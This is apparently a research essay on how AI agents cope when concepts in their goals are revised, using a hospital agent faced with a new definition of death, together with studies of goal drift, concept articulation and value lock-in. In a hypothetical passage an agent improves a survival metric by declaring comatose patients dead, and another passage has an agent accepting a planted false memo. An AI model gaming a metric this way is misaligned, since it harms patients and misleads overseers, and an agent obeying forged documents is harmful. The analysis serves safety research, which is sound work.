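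*Science-informed normativity* (2022), an essay on how scientific discoveries affect values, considers two people who accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. Little changes for a utilitarian who cares about everyone's pleasure, but an egoist who cared only about their own no longer has a single "future self" in their ontology. The essay suggests that a reasonable egoist will begin to care somewhat about people who are partly them. But the old goal contains no rule for how much to care about someone who is 30% the same person, because it was stated without such people in mind.

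Another view is that people also have preferences about how their concepts should change, so an AI should learn how its users would want it to handle a revision rather than apply a general method from outside.

Separating familiar cases from new ones narrows the disagreement between the two sides. If every reasonable reading of the old goal implies the same verdict on a case, a translation has to preserve that verdict. If the readings imply different verdicts, the old goal doesn't determine the answer, and someone has to choose. A good method of translation could still be used to detect and report the conflict.

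### A hospital agent and a new definition of death

For most of history, a person who permanently lost heartbeat, breathing or brain function soon lost the other two, so doctors could treat death as a single event. With a mechanical ventilator, a patient's heart can now keep beating for some time after the brain has permanently stopped working, and many countries have come to count such a patient as dead.

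Suppose a hospital uses an agent whose goal is to keep patients alive. Everything it has learned about death comes from older material, and the hospital then adopts the newer definition. Let h, b and n be 1 if a patient has a heartbeat, breathing and brain function, and 0 if not. A simple way to value a patient's condition is

V = w₁h + w₂b + w₃n, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1

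In the older material, living patients have all three signs and dead patients have none, so V is 1 for the living and 0 for the dead, whatever the three weights are. A patient with no brain function who is on a ventilator has a heartbeat and breathing, so V = w₁ + w₂. This can be anything from 0 to 1, and no amount of the older material could show which value is right.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. A concept that worked in a coarse model has several natural extensions to a finer one, which agree on all the old cases but disagree on some new ones. Adding detail does not always splinter a goal. For example, if the agent only learned to distinguish blood groups, every version of V would still agree. When a goal does splinter, the system can detect that its candidate goals disagree and then ask for guidance or act more cautiously.

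### If training put the goal in the weights

Training can give a model a lasting preference for some outcomes without anyone writing that preference down. Suppose training on the older material has produced something like V, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the ventilator patient scores 0.8. When the hospital puts the new definition in the agent's context, the agent can correctly state that the patient is dead. But the patient still has a heartbeat and assisted breathing, and the three weights are frozen, so the score remains 0.8 and the agent continues to protect the patient.

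Frozen weights don't make this outcome inevitable. The learned preference might respond to a single feature, "this patient is alive", which the model computes from its whole context. The new definition could change that feature from 1 to 0, and the preference would change with it. This is the commenter's hopeful reply to the diamond problem, applied to a language model.

The two agents behave identically on all the older cases, so ordinary testing before the revision can't tell them apart. Checking whether an agent can state the new definition doesn't distinguish them either, because an agent could state it correctly without applying it. GPT-4, for instance, could state the directions of a rotated compass but rarely applied them correctly. The new definition could also be represented in the agent's hidden states without affecting its behavior.

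### If the goal is written in the instructions

The hospital could instead write "Keep patients alive" in the text that the agent receives at the start of each run. The agent's weights supply the ordinary meaning of "alive", and the hospital can add a sentence with the new definition. This is much easier than retraining, and the hospital can undo it by deleting the sentence.

The drawback is that the agent reinterprets the instruction in every run. Two copies with identical weights may treat the same patient differently if one has the new policy in its context and the other has an old textbook. During a long run, the software may also summarise earlier text to save space. If the summary keeps the goal but leaves out the definition, "alive" may go back to its old meaning without anyone intending it.

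The setting can affect a model's values too. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to act on one value at the expense of another. The paper compares how four widely used models responded to matched items presented as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed strikingly different priorities in the two formats. The tasks didn't involve redefined goals, but the result suggests that a chat model's explanation of an instruction is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

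Trained and written goals are not fully separate. A written goal affects a model only because the model was trained to follow instructions, and the model interprets the goal's words using meanings it learned in training. An agent with a written goal may therefore also keep applying an old definition after reading a new one.

### Keeping an outdated concept or accepting any new one

Suppose the agent also finds, in the hospital's files, a false memo stating that patients count as dead after 30 days without responding. The table shows how three patients would be classified.

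| Patient | Older definition | New definition | False memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| In a coma for six weeks, with some brain function | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| On a ventilator, with permanent loss of all brain function | Alive | Dead | Dead |

An agent that sticks to the older definition keeps treating the third patient. It may deny an intensive-care bed to someone who could recover, or resist an organ donation that the patient agreed to. An agent that accepts any definition in its context stops protecting the second patient, who is alive under both of the hospital's definitions.

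The second failure doesn't require an attacker. If the hospital measures the agent by the share of patients who survive, a convenient definition of death can improve the figure. Suppose 2 of 20 patients are in long comas and later die, so 90% survive. If the agent counts those two as dead before the measurement begins, all 18 remaining patients survive and the figure rises to 100%, although no patient is better off.

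Remedies for one failure can easily make the other worse. If the hospital trained the agent to keep its understanding of "alive" whatever it reads, the agent would ignore both the false memo and the new definition. If the hospital trained it to follow the latest document in its context, the agent would accept both. As a compromise, the hospital could train the agent to require more evidence before accepting a revision, but this would block some genuine revisions along with the false ones.

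A better way of telling genuine revisions from false ones would reduce both failures. For example, the agent could accept a definition only if it carries a digital signature from the hospital's medical board. This would stop the false memo, but not a mistake by the board. It would also make the goal depend on another concept, that of the medical board. If the hospital merged with another that has its own board, the agent would have to decide whose signature counts. Identifying the programmers in the diamond example raises the same difficulty.

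The agent can also consider which mistakes it could correct later. Ventilating a dead patient for another day has drawbacks, but withdrawing treatment from a living one is irreversible. The agent should therefore keep treating both while it waits for the staff to answer. This works because continuing treatment is a fairly safe default. An agent allocating a single donated liver has no similar option, because someone may die while it waits.

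The redefinition experiments give little basis for predicting which failure is more likely. Some models kept using the old meaning, while others readily adopted the new one. None of those tasks gave the model a goal that the new meaning would affect.

### How well a written definition conveys a concept

A written goal also depends on whether words can convey the intended concept to a model. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, using criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

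1. One model, the transmitter, receives a written criterion and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and labels but not the criterion. It writes a criterion that would produce those labels.
3. The transmitter applies the reconstructed criterion to new texts.
4. The researchers compare the new labels with those that the original criterion gives.

The researchers measured the match as *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two sets are unrelated. For a question with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a perfect match gives 1 bit. The researchers first searched for the best wording of each criterion, so that a badly worded prompt would not be mistaken for a weak concept.

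They tested 1,270 criteria from fields such as humour, peer review, patents and computer code, using 14 open models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion weights. For each criterion, they fitted a curve to show how the match improved with more capable models, and compared it with the match for simple rules that software can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result | Criteria | Share | Typical content |
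|---|---|---|---|
| Already reaches the level of the simple rules | 321 | 25% | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
| Still improving with more capable models | 884 | 70% | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levels off below the simple rules | 65 | 5% | Identity and social groups, such as a comic voice |

The middle group is the least certain, because a curve that is still rising may level off later. The 65 criteria in the last group did not improve enough with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help either.

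Spangher and colleagues expected examples to succeed where definitions failed, since people can often show what they can't explain. They added two "yes" and two "no" examples to the definition of each of 449 criteria. With the two models that benefited, the average gain was 0.006 bits, but differences of up to about 0.054 bits could be noise. Only four criteria improved by more than that with both models, about as many as would be expected by chance.

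The 65 difficult criteria are not meaningless. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on 76% of those. For example, trained annotators largely agree on whom a dark-humour meme targets. But the people in these studies labelled material directly, which is easier than inferring a rule from someone else's labels, and the other 28 criteria have no such studies.

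For goals, this suggests that some revisions are much easier to write down than others. A definition of death based on clinical signs resembles the criteria that models already convey well. An instruction to preserve a patient's dignity may, like the difficult criteria, depend more on the customs of a family or community. However, the study included no medical criteria and did not test whether an agent acts on a definition it is given.

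### Goal drift and the missing experiment

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing aims during a long task. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with an increasing tendency to repeat patterns in the context as the context grew.

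Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of how much current agents drift. Testing current models the same way wouldn't answer the question here either, because a test of goal drift treats the original goal as correct and counts departures from it as failures. Such a test could give a perfect score to an agent that ignored every revision, and it could record drift if the hospital agent stopped ventilating the third patient after reading the new definition.

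No experiment appears to have directly tested whether a frozen language-model agent correctly revises a concept in its own goal. Researchers could test this with two versions of the same model, one trained to pursue a goal and the other given the goal as text. Each version would receive a genuine revision in some runs and a false one in others. The researchers would then check how the agents acted, both in cases where the revision should change their behavior and in cases where it shouldn't. They would need to report acceptance rates for genuine and false revisions separately, because a combined score could hide the fact that an agent accepts every revision.

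### Goals that last longer than their concepts

Developers replace most of today's models within a few years, which limits how long an outdated concept in the weights can do harm. Written goals can last longer, since an organisation can give the same instructions to successive models. Each new model may interpret them differently.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of goals without error. Institutions built on such systems could then pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim this would be feasible but do not predict that anyone will do it.

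If they are right, a goal could last many times longer than the concepts used to state it. Science has had quantum theory for only about a century. Perfect copying would preserve the goal's wording, but it would not supply answers for cases that its writers never imagined. The better such a system resists change, the longer it would keep any concept that its writers got wrong.

Preserving the reasons for a goal along with its wording might help. In an example from Arbital, people believe that heat is a fluid called caloric and decide that they value this fluid. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. Or they could go back to the feelings about warmth that had led them to the theory, and connect those to the motion of particles. An agent whose instructions mention only caloric has no record of those feelings. The hospital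 could likewise record why it wants patients kept alive, which would help the agent with cases that its definition of death does not cover. But the recorded reasons would also give the agent more room for interpretation, and a false memo could appeal to them.
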